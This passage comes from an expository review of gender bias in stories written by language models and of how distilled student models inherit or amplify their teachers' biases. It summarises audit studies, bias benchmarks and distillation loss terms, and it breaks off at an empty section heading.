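In the largest of these studies of portrayal, *Once Upon a Bias*, Sayumi Muthukumarana and colleagues had 16 models write bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. The prompts specified the storyteller (such as a mother, an uncle or a teacher), the family's country of origin, and whether the listener was a daughter or a son. With 12 storytellers, 35 countries and five stories per model for each combination, the design called for 67,200 stories, of which 62,873 were usable.

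These are matched stories in which the prompt sets the listener's gender, so the plot cannot have influenced it. However, the hero of a story for a son may be a girl or a rabbit.

The researchers counted words from two established lists. Agency words concern initiative, independence and getting things done. Communion words concern warmth, kindness and cooperation. There were 32.14 agency words per 1,000 in the stories for daughters and 34.88 in those for sons. Dividing one rate by the other gives the rate ratio:

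34.88 / 32.14 ≈ 1.085.

The ratio of 1.085 means that agency words were 8.5 per cent more frequent in the stories for sons. Communion words were 6.7 per cent less frequent in those stories, at 46.00 per 1,000 compared with 49.33, a ratio of about 0.933. Both percentages come from comparing stories with the same model, storyteller and country.

Two 200-word stories for a son would contain about one extra agency word, and three would contain about two fewer communion words. Like the topic differences in GPT-3's stories, these differences show only over a large number of stories.

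A ratio can also make a small difference look dramatic when the words counted are rare. Career words were 112 per cent more frequent in the stories for sons, but this was a rise from about one word in 59,000 to one in 27,000, and the whole collection contained only 320 of them.

When the researchers pooled the models, stories for sons used agency words more often and communion words less often, whatever the storyteller or country. They also divided the agency ratio by the communion ratio and found that the balance of agency to communion words was 16 per cent higher in stories for sons. This balance was higher for sons in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, although the difference for Mistral 7B was too small to be certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent Claude model tested, had the largest difference, at about 49 per cent.

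It is less certain that the sons' stories have more enterprising heroes. Three people read 50 pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair showed more agency, more communion and so on. Their judgements of communion correlated fairly well with the word counts (0.67), but for agency the correlation was only 0.25, and the margin of error included zero. A story can describe a girl outwitting a dragon without using any words from the agency list, or call a boy "determined" when he does very little. The counts also cover every character in a story. For these reasons, they are weak evidence about who does what in the plot, though they are good evidence of a difference in vocabulary.

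The study has no human bedtime stories for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models exaggerate a habit of human parents and authors. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* compared GPT-3.5's stories with human stories written from the same prompts and found similar gender biases in both. According to Muthukumarana and colleagues, *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of children's stories by language models, also found that the main character's attributes varied with gender and culture.

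### Talking animals and characters without a gender

In the studies of occupations, nearly every character was a man or a woman. Animal characters let a model easily avoid choosing a gender, because English allows "it". In *Neutrality Bites*, Imani Finkley, Yuanxi Li and Melanie Walsh had six models continue a story from an opening such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". With seven animals, four places and several sampling temperatures, the models produced 23,800 short stories. A program then found the pronouns that referred to the animal.

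The animal was male in 40.6 per cent of the stories and female in 2.2 per cent. In the other 57.2 per cent, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. Only 8 of 3,400 bears were female. More than half of the female characters were cats.

For comparison, the researchers used an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed almost the same opening. The last column of the table gives the female share of the characters with a gender.

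| Writer | No gender (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Female share of gendered characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

People made the animal female six times as often as the models did. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because people saw only the opening about the river, and the models wrote more female characters there than in the other places. In the river stories alone, the models made the animal female 2.8 per cent of the time and male 31.6 per cent. People made it female almost five times as often as that, and also made it male more often than the models did. The people were volunteers who followed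 a data-journalism site, *The Pudding*, and may not be typical.

The program probably missed few female characters. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, it found every female animal but also wrongly labelled some others as female, so the true share may be lower than 2.2 per cent.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the models avoid gender so often. Walsh hypothesizes in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that developers use neutrality to avoid bias when a prompt is ambiguous. If so, the policy is inconsistent even within one company, since GPT-5.1 made the animal male far more often than the older GPT-4o.

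*Neutrality Bites* argues that this kind of neutrality erases women. A parent who generates many animal stories will find plenty of male heroes, many animals called "it", and hardly any female characters. The researchers argue that visibility in stories matters both to the people portrayed and to readers unlike them. They want developers to train models to distribute genders more evenly across characters instead of suppressing gender.

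There is also a good case for neutral wording. The prompt does not give the bear a gender, so "it" adds no assumption, and readers can imagine the bear as they like. People often call animals "it", and nearly half of the survey's participants also left the gender out. Neutral wording also avoids making every character male or female. The researchers say they welcome gender-neutral language in general. But they argue that the models' neutral wording was not a way of including nonbinary characters, since only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal, and that "it" may make a talking character seem like an object.

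Whether the stories are fair depends largely on whether they are judged one at a time or as a collection. No single story about an ungendered bear is unfair to anybody. The absence of female bears shows only across many stories, and a model writing one story at a time has no access to the others. However, the usual reason for not guessing gender is weaker in fiction. A model can be wrong about a real doctor's gender, but an invented bear has no actual gender to get wrong, and human authors make such choices all the time.

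The main problem seems to be how the models assign gender, rather than how often they leave the animal neutral. When a model assigned a gender, the animal was male 95 per cent of the time. If developers only stopped their models from writing "it", and the newly gendered characters followed the same pattern, the stories would have many more male bears but very few more female ones. The more neutral models did not consistently have a worse gender balance. OLMo 3 was the most neutral and came closest to the human share of female characters, while Mistral Medium, the next most neutral, was the furthest from it. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give little support to the claim in *Neutrality Bites* that relying on neutrality makes the bias worse. They do support the paper's proposal to change how models assign gender.

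A student model trained on these stories would encounter about 19 male animals for every female one. The neutral stories would not change that ratio, because they use no gendered pronouns for the animals.

### Tests in which men come off worse

Some biases in later models disfavor men, or at least contradict the older stereotypes. The evidence comes from short answers and advice rather than stories, and results from short tests do not always hold for long texts.

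Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave OpenAI's models phrases in the style of a young child, such as one about a doll and a counterpart about a Superman figure, and asked who might have written them. They scored each answer 0 if it matched the stereotype and 1 if it went against it. GPT-4o averaged 0.25 on masculine phrases and 0.03 on feminine ones, so it attributed masculine phrases to girls much more often than feminine phrases to boys. This resembles Spillner's finding that women became doctors while men did not become nurses.

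Two years later, *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) repeated the test on ten newer models and found that the pattern was no longer general. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 treated the two kinds of phrase almost equally. Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned the same way as GPT-4o, although Sonnet's result was no longer significant without the phrases that stated the writer's gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 leaned the other way. Gemini scored 0.31 on feminine phrases and 0.01 on masculine ones, meaning that it sometimes paired a phrase about a doll with a boy but hardly ever paired one about a Superman figure with a girl.

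A model that treats men and women alike on one test may not do so on another. Bolzoni and Capraro also asked the models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to abuse a person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5's average rating was 1.04 when the victim was a woman and 6.10 when the victim was a man. Claude Fable 5's averages were much closer, at 4.79 and 5.06, but it refused to answer in 16 of 50 attempts about a woman and in none about a man. Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman.

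In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary situation, in which somebody describes their own bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. In one example, the writer keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money meant for the bees' winter sugar. The researchers wrote a set of 1,298 such scenarios, called GAMA-Bench, with each scenario in a version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman".

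All ten models tested were harsher on men in the scenarios about couples. On average, the replies placed the full blame on the writer 23 percentage points more often when the writer was a man. But the partner's gender also changed, from boyfriend to girlfriend, so some of the gap may reflect concern for a female victim. In scenarios about colleagues and strangers, only the writer's gender changed, and the gap was about 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten models, scored all the replies, so any bias of its own could have affected the scores.

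### Which models researchers have tested

| Study | Text | Newer models among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Spillner | Stories about jobs | GPT-3.5 only |
| Chen and colleagues | Story openings about jobs | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mickel and colleagues | Biographies and personas | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B |
| *Neutrality Bites* | Animal stories | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| *Once Upon a Bias* | Bedtime stories | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
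| Si and colleagues | Advice | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Bolzoni and Capraro | Short answers | GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 |

The most recent model tested on stories in the table is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, while the tests of short answers extend to Claude Fable 5, from June. None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra.

Results for older models are a poor guide to models that have not been tested. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the share of male animals rose from 40 to 65 per cent, and between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, the uneven treatment of girls' and boys' phrases disappeared. The prompt matters at least as much as the model. GPT-4o's characters were mostly women when it wrote about jobs, but only 3 per cent were female when it wrote about animals. A developer who used GPT-4o to write training stories for a student model could end up with too many female characters or almost none,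 depending on the subjects requested.

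## What counts as an inherited bias and how to test for it

Suppose a developer has GPT-4o write stories about doctors and lawyers and trains a small model on them, and the small model then makes nearly all its doctors women. The small model may have learned this from GPT-4o, or it may have done the same before it trained on the stories. To find out, a researcher needs to know how the small model would behave without that training.

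### Inheritance and amplification

A student has inherited a bias if the bias is there because of the teacher's signal (its probabilities, text or labels). Measuring this means training the same student twice, once on the teacher's signal and once on a comparable signal from elsewhere. If B is a bias score on a fixed test, with higher numbers for more bias, then

inheritance = B(student trained on the teacher's signal) − B(same student trained on the other signal).

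Both versions of the student must start with the same parameters and get the same amount of training. The training data for the comparison version depends on the teacher's signal. If the signal is text, the data could be human answers to the same prompts, and if it is labels, people's labels for the same comments. If the signal is probabilities, the data could be the same text without them, so that the student learns only from the words that occur. Chance also affects training, for example through the order of the examples, so researchers should train each version several times and compare the averages.

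Amplification compares the student with its teacher:

amplification = B(student trained on the teacher's signal) − B(teacher).

A positive result means the student is more biased than the teacher. A student can inherit a bias without amplifying it, and it can be more biased than its teacher for reasons unrelated to the teacher.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the word more loosely in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, defining bias inheritance as "the propagation and amplification of biases" when a model trains on potentially biased data. Their experiments come closer to the strict definition. They kept the training set for gender at 3,600 examples and varied the share written by a model from 0 to 50 per cent, with the rest written by humans. If a bias grows steadily with that share, any other cause would also have to grow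 with it. However, the model-written text came mainly from the model being trained, so we can infer less from the results about small students of larger teachers.

The result also depends on the training data chosen for comparison. Lucy and Bamman found similar gender stereotypes in GPT-3's stories and in novels, so a student trained on GPT-3's stories might be no more biased than one trained on novels. It would then have inherited no bias relative to the novels, but it could have inherited a great deal relative to stories that a researcher had balanced for gender. A developer could use the first comparison to find out whether using GPT-3 instead of human writers made the student more biased, and the second to find out whether GPT-3's stories taught it stereotypes at all.

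### Other reasons for bias in a student

Most student models have already been trained as language models before distillation begins, on much the same web text as their teachers. That shared text alone may lead both to link nurses to women.

A student's small size can also make it more biased. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, suggest that a model with limited capacity favours the dominant patterns in its training text and gets little practice at rare or context-dependent behaviour. For example, a small model might learn that nurses are usually "she" and then use "she" for a nurse called Tom. The student may still match its teacher on ordinary measures of performance. Shubham and colleagues studied truthfulness and ethics, so their explanation is only plausible for social bias. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) offers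 some support, as it found that in many cases students relied on misleading shortcuts more than their teachers did.

Finally, further training of any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) trained models on answers to 52,000 ordinary prompts and measured how often they produced toxic text. Toxicity rose by at least 8 per cent in five of six cases. In two of the six, the model had trained on its own answers, so at least one model became more toxic without an outside teacher, possibly because the new training weakened its safety training.

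### An example with invented numbers

Imagine a test that offers a model two ways to complete a sentence, one stereotyped and one that goes against the stereotype. An unbiased model would choose the stereotype half the time. A company trains a small chatbot on a large model's replies to customers, and for comparison trains further copies on human replies and on a second large model's replies to the same customers. All the scores here are invented:

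| Model | Stereotyped choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 70 |
| Student before distillation | 64 |
| Student trained on the teacher's replies | 66 |
| Same student trained on human replies | 58 |
| Same student trained on a second teacher's replies | 63 |

The teacher's replies left the student 8 points more biased than human replies would have, and by the definition those 8 points are inherited. The company might still conclude that distillation had reduced the problem, because the student ended up 4 points less biased than its teacher. Comparing the student before and after distillation also understates the inherited bias. The student was already biased, and its bias rose by only 2 points, but human replies would have lowered it by 6.

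The student trained on human replies still chose the stereotype 58 per cent of the time. That part of the bias did not come from the teacher, and may come from web text or from the student's size.

### What each comparison can rule out

| Comparison | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | None of the rival explanations | Web text, size, lost safety training |
| Student before and after | Bias the student already had | Effects of any further training, such as lost safety training |
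| Teacher's data and human data | Earlier bias, size, and effects that any further training would have | Differences in style, length or subject between the two sets |
| One teacher's data and another's | The same, and effects common to all model-written text | Whether both teachers passed on a bias they share |

The comparison with human data fits the definition most closely, but it works only if the two datasets are well matched. For instance, if the teacher's replies include polite refusals and the human replies don't, the two datasets may weaken the student's safety training to different degrees.

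Shimabucoro and colleagues' results show how much the choice of comparison matters. They trained three models on answers by LLaMA 2 7B or Mixtral 8x7B, so that two of the models served as both teachers and students. One of their tests was StereoSet, in which a model fills a gap in a sentence and a score of 50 means no overall preference for stereotypes. The gender scores were:

| Student | Before training | After LLaMA 2 7B's answers | After Mixtral's answers |
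|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 66.05 | 65.20 | 65.34 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 69.09 | 63.67 | 66.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.06 | 65.44 | 65.79 |

All the students became less biased on this test, including the two that trained on their own answers. LLaMA 2 13B scored below its teacher's 66.05 after training on LLaMA 2 7B's answers. No student was trained on human answers, so it is unclear whether that would have lowered the scores further.

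Swapping the teacher changed LLaMA 2 13B's score by about 3 points, although the two teachers' own scores were almost identical. A teacher's test score therefore seems to be a poor guide to how its text will affect a student. The difference could also be due to chance, since the table gives only one score per pairing and no margin of error.

### Students that have forgotten gender

Training a small student on a teacher's text could improve its bias score by damaging its ability to tell which words imply a gender. Such a student might fill in "he" and "she" equally often after "The nurse said that", which a bias test would count as fair, but it would also do so after "My grandmother said that", where "she" is more likely.

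The definition can't detect this, because it relies only on the bias score. Researchers therefore also need to test whether the student still uses gender correctly when the text states it. The benchmark DiFair scores this ability together with bias. The phrase "vacuous neutrality", from the title of *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small language models, fits such a student.

### BBQ

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) built its 58,492 questions from 325 handwritten templates. The questions cover nine kinds of bias, including age, gender, race and religion, as well as two combinations of them.

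In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The possible answers are the girl, the boy, and a phrase such as "not known", which is correct because the text gives no evidence about either child's ability. A second version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, so the right answer is the girl. Other versions swap the two children or ask who is good at maths, so that a model can't score well just by choosing one word more often.

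For questions with enough information, the bias score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1.

The bias score runs from −1, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every answer fits it. For questions without enough information, Parrish and colleagues multiply this score by the share of wrong answers, because a stereotyped guess does more harm if the model makes it often.

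The multiplication can hide large differences. Take two invented models that each answer 100 questions without enough information:

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Model B | 20 | 44 | 36 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |

Model B has the lower bias score, but it makes an unfounded guess about someone 80 times out of 100 and gives nearly three times as many stereotyped answers. If A were the teacher and B the student, the bias score alone would suggest a slight improvement, so researchers should also report accuracy. A student that always answered "unknown" would have perfect accuracy on questions that lack enough information, but it would get every question that has enough information wrong.

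When a question did not give enough information to answer, about 77 per cent of the errors made by UnifiedQA, the most accurate model Parrish and colleagues tested, matched the stereotype. In one template about two students' rooms, it chose the obese student as the sloppy one 80 per cent of the time and never as the tidy one. The researchers warn that a bias score near zero does not prove a model is unbiased, since each category has only a few templates and all concern stereotypes in the United States.

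### The equitability ratio

BOLD is a collection of sentence openings that a model continues in its own words. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, used its 10,195 openings about professions, taken from Wikipedia, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". They scored each word in the continuation by how far its vector points from "he" towards "she". The most strongly gendered word determines whether the text counts as male, female or neutral. For each group of professions, with m male texts and f female ones, the equitability ratio is

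min(m/f, f/m).

If a model writes 60 male texts and 30 female ones about engineers, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means balance.

In Gupta and colleagues' study, the teacher, a small version of GPT-2, averaged 0.561 and its student averaged 0.492, so the student was less balanced. But the student had half as many layers, and the main results don't include a model of that size trained without a teacher. The gap is therefore evidence of amplification, but it doesn't show how much of its bias the student inherited.

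Equal ratios can also mislead. A teacher that wrote twice as many male texts as female ones and a student that did the reverse would both score 0.5, although their biases are opposite. The ratio also ignores neutral texts, so a model with 6 male texts, 3 female ones and 991 neutral ones would score 0.5 too. Reporting the male, female and neutral counts avoids both problems.

### Word-association tests

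The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, looks inside a model instead of at its answers. It uses the similarity between word vectors to measure whether, for example, men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers. For each name w, the test calculates

a(w) = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words.

It then compares the average of a(w) for men's names with the average for women's names. A later version, CEAT, does this for language models in which a word's vector changes with its context.

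These tests take little compute, but they require access to the model's internal vectors, so they can't be used on closed teachers. Their results can also differ from those of tests on the text a model writes. Gupta and colleagues, for example, made their student's texts much more balanced without improving its results on CEAT.

### Auditing long stories

To audit long texts, researchers have a model write thousands of stories from matched prompts and count the differences between them. *Once Upon a Bias* did this with bedtime stories for daughters and sons. The audit can use the same kind of text that the student will write for users, and it also works on teachers whose weights are not public.

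A single summary score can make different biases look alike. In *Once Upon a Bias*, the balance of agency to communion words was about 8 per cent higher in stories for sons with GPT-4.1 and 10 per cent higher with Gemma 3 12B. But GPT-4.1's increase came mostly from using fewer communion words for sons, while Gemma's came mostly from using more agency words. If one of these models had been the other's student, the similar scores would have looked like inheritance, even though they came from changes in different kinds of words.

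Small models may also fail to write enough usable stories. For this reason, the study excluded Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, from its comparisons between models. An audit of a student model should report such failures, because the remaining stories may not be typical.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that short tests predict the results of long audits, so it gives no reason to replace the audits with short tests. The short test gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female words as the next word. For the long audits, the models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users, and reading exercises for people learning English. All the tasks used the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

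For each task they calculated three scores:

- Neutrality is the average size of the gap between male and female results, whichever is larger.
- Skew is the average of male minus female, so it shows an overall preference for one gender.
- Stereotype is the average of stereotyped minus counter-stereotyped results.

A model that made every character a woman would have an extreme skew but a stereotype score of zero, since half the occupations are mostly male.

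If the short test were a good guide, models would come out in roughly the same order on the short and long tasks. The rank correlations with the short test, where 1 would mean the same order, were:

| Long task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. The long tasks did not predict one another well either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. The short test ranked the middle-sized of three Llama 2 models as the least biased on all three scores, but the long tasks agreed in three cases out of nine, as often as a random choice would.

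These results don't establish that the tests are unrelated. Lum and colleagues tested nine models, but GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide the probabilities that the short test needs, which left seven. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. It also covers only the gender of people in different jobs, and its short test was not BBQ. Still, a developer who relies on a short test needs evidence that it works, and this study found none. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) similarly found that common bias measures did not reliably show which groups would lose out when a model's predictions determined who received a limited resource.

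Matching BBQ scores for a teacher and its distilled student are weak evidence of whether their stories share a bias, so the student needs to be tested on the kind of text it will produce.

### Stereotypes in a model's reasoning

A bias might show in a model's reasoning even if it doesn't change the answer. Messi Lee and the psychologist Calvin Lai tested this in a study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2026. The preprint, *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), adapts a psychological test in which people sort words as fast as they can. People usually take longer when the sorting rule goes against a familiar association. Lee and Lai counted the tokens in a model's reasoning instead of measuring time.

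For example, they told a model to always group men with career and women with family, then asked it to sort the name "Steve". In the other condition, they reversed the rule. They ran ten such tests on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 per cent more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern on most of the tests.

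Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on race and gender, producing longer reasoning when the rule matched the stereotype. It also refused 21 per cent of the requests, and 84 per cent of its refusals were for rules that matched the stereotype. o3-mini refused 6 per cent of the requests, and 85 per cent of its refusals were for rules that went against the stereotype.

Longer reasoning is not in itself unfair treatment, since the model may just be checking an unusual instruction. All five models also used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words, so the test detects familiar associations whether or not they are harmful. It could still be useful for closed teachers, since OpenAI hid the content of o3-mini's reasoning but reported its length. A student trained on a teacher's written reasoning might pick up the same pattern, but Lee and Lai did not compare students with their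 teachers.

Reasoning can also reduce bias in the final answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning first reduced models' bias on tests of association by up to 91 per cent, though the effect varied with the model and the kind of bias. Anyone comparing a teacher that reasons before answering with a student that doesn't could therefore mistake the effect of reasoning for an effect of distillation.

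## Bias passed on through the teacher's word probabilities

A student trained on its teacher's word probabilities learns to match all of them, including the stereotyped ones, so distillation seems bound to pass bias on. Some experiments with small models such as BERT and GPT-2 found students more biased than their teachers, while others found them less biased.

### The training loss

A loss is a number that training minimizes. Gupta and colleagues describe the typical loss for distilling a language model as the sum of two terms, calculated at each position in the training text.

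The first term is the cross-entropy on the real next word. Suppose the text reads "She works as a nurse" and the student has processed the first four words. If P_s(nurse) is the student's probability for "nurse", the term is

CE = −log P_s(nurse).

With natural logarithms, this term is 2.3 if the student gave "nurse" a probability of 0.10, 4.6 if it gave 0.01, and 0 if it gave 1. Ordinary training uses only this term, so it needs no teacher.

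The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's whole list of probabilities is from the teacher's:

KL(P_t ‖ P_s) = Σ P_t(y) log [P_t(y) / P_s(y)],

where the sum runs over all words y. It is 0 when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. It differs from the cross-entropy between the two lists only by an amount that depends on the teacher, so training on either has the same effect. (Gupta and colleagues put the student first and the teacher second. That version weighs mismatches differently, but it also reaches 0 only when the lists match.)

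Developers often give the two terms different weights:

loss = (1 − α) × CE + α × KL.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the teacher counts.

### An invented example with nurses

Suppose a teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 0.10 after "She works as a" and 0.02 after "He works as a". In the balanced training text, "nurse" follows each opening 6 per cent of the time. The table compares three possible students. Each penalty is the amount by which a term exceeds its minimum, summed over the two openings, with all words other than "nurse" treated as a single word.

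| Student | "nurse" after "She" | "nurse" after "He" | Penalty from the text | Penalty from the teacher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Matches the teacher | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Halfway between them | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The teacher's term is smallest for the student that copies the fivefold gap, whatever the text contains. If both terms have equal weight, the student halfway between text and teacher has the lowest total. It makes "nurse" twice as probable after "she" as after "he", although the text contains no such difference. In general, the best probability for the student is

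P_s = α × (teacher's probability) + (1 − α) × (share in the text).

A student trained on the balanced text alone would have no gap, so the whole gap comes from the teacher. Balancing the training text is not enough to remove a bias when the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities.

The formula describes a student that matches all the teacher's probabilities. Real students are often too small to do this, so their bias also depends on which probabilities they get wrong.

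### Evidence that students are more biased

Much of the evidence concerns BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. Its student DistilBERT has 6 layers instead of 12 and about 40 per cent fewer parameters. Its training loss combines the two terms above, applied to the hidden word, with a third that aligns its internal vectors with BERT's. RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa are a similar teacher and student.

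*Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases* (Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2021) compares BERT with DistilBERT and RoBERTa with DistilRoBERTa. One of its tests takes sentences about emotions, such as "My brother feels afraid", and checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the male or the female version. The bias towards the male versions had effect sizes of 4.2 to 4.6 in RoBERTa, depending on the emotion, and about 12.5 in DistilRoBERTa. It was also larger in DistilBERT than in BERT.

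The pattern was less consistent for race. On the same sentences, the effect sizes nearly doubled from BERT to DistilBERT but halved from RoBERTa to DistilRoBERTa. An effect size is an average gap divided by the variation in the scores, so it can rise because a student's scores vary less, even if the gap stays the same.

In *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022) started from Silva and colleagues' finding and asked which part of the training was responsible. Their results show what changes the student's bias score, but not that DistilBERT is more biased than its teacher, BERT, because the paper reports no score for BERT.

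They measured bias with SEAT, a version of the word-association test WEAT that puts the words into bland sentences such as "This is a …" and compares the vectors of whole sentences. Six tests measure whether male and female names or pronouns are closer to words about career or family, maths or arts, and science or arts. A score of 0 means no association, and the maximum is about 2.

Ahn and colleagues trained their own DistilBERT on 30 per cent of the usual text. With all three terms in the loss, its gender bias score averaged 0.992. When they left out the term for the teacher's probabilities, they reported a lower average of 0.670, although the six scores they list for this version average 0.697. The student's score on GLUE, a set of general language tasks, also fell, from 76.7 to 75.2. The researchers conclude that the teacher's probabilities improve the student's grasp of language but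 worsen its gender bias. They also attribute the bias to the student's size, because versions with fewer layers had higher bias scores (the correlation between layers and bias was −0.82).

This experiment comes close to testing inheritance, since both versions trained on the same text and only one received the teacher's probabilities. But nearly three-quarters of the fall came from the test of names with maths and arts, where the score dropped from 1.428 to 0.139. The scores for pronouns with maths and with science both rose.

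This kind of test may also be unreliable. Silva and colleagues point out that WEAT's word lists for maths and science overlap, yet one version of BERT scored −0.04 on maths and 0.57 on science. They then trained a RoBERTa model with an extra penalty that brought its WEAT scores close to zero, but the model remained significantly biased on their other tests.

As a remedy, Ahn and colleagues propose mixup, which blends the two words of a gendered pair during distillation. When "she" or "he" occurs in the text, for example, the student receives a mixture of the two words' vectors:

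λ × (vector for "he") + (1 − λ) × (vector for "she"),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The training target is the same mixture of the teacher's outputs for the two words. This lowered the average SEAT score from 0.992 to 0.738 and left the GLUE average at 76.7.

Most of the improvement was in the pronoun tests, whose average fell from 0.65 to 0.27. The average for the name tests fell only from 1.34 to 1.20. A likely reason is that the list of ten word pairs includes three pairs of pronouns but only one pair of names, Mary and John.

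### Looking for the part responsible

If one component of BERT produced the bias, developers could remove it or leave it out of the student. In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) searched for such a component using 217,197 short biographies, from which the models had to predict each person's occupation.

They trained each model on two versions of the data, one with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation and one that kept the original imbalance. They measured unfairness as the gap between a model's accuracy for women and for men, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap was 0.13 with the balanced data and 0.42 with the imbalanced data.

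If the bias sat in one layer, models trained on the two versions of the data should differ most in that layer. The researchers compared the models layer by layer and found no significant difference in any layer.

They then switched off attention heads, the components that determine which other words a model uses to interpret each word. Switching off a head changed the fairness for some occupations, but different heads mattered when they repeated the training. They switched off each head in all layers at once, so they could have missed an effect confined to one head in one layer.

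DistilBERT was about as fair as BERT for most occupations, and at least as fair for those with the most unequal numbers of women and men. This is evidence about the models' decisions, not about how they describe women and men.

### Teachers' errors on small groups

A student can also copy a teacher's mistakes about particular groups. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found in *Teacher's pet* (2021) that distillation can make such mistakes worse while improving average accuracy. They compared each student with the same model trained only on the correct labels, so the student's size cannot explain the difference.

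Most of their experiments used image classifiers. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, distillation raised one student's average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on the ten hardest categories by 2.6 points.

The problem seems to arise when the teacher is confidently wrong. Lukasik and colleagues studied this on another set of images, in which some categories had few examples. They sorted the categories into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave a wrong answer more probability than the right one, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those groups. When the teacher favors a wrong answer, the KL term pulls the student away from the correct label.

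They found a similar pattern when predicting whether people earned at least $50,000. Distillation raised accuracy by 3.10 points overall but lowered it by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 for Black women. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees.

On CIFAR-100, an image collection with equal numbers of images in each category, distillation instead raised accuracy on the hardest category by 3.33 points. None of the experiments used a language model, so it is only a conjecture that distillation would have similar effects on, for example, sentences about male nurses, which are rare in most training text.

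Lukasik and colleagues' main remedy is to use a smaller α for categories in which the teacher does badly. In one ImageNet experiment, this recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to distillation on the ten hardest categories. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a theoretical paper about statistical errors in general, argues that weighting and similar fixes reduce the effect of a teacher's errors but still train the student to imitate the teacher.

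### Evidence that distillation reduces stereotyping

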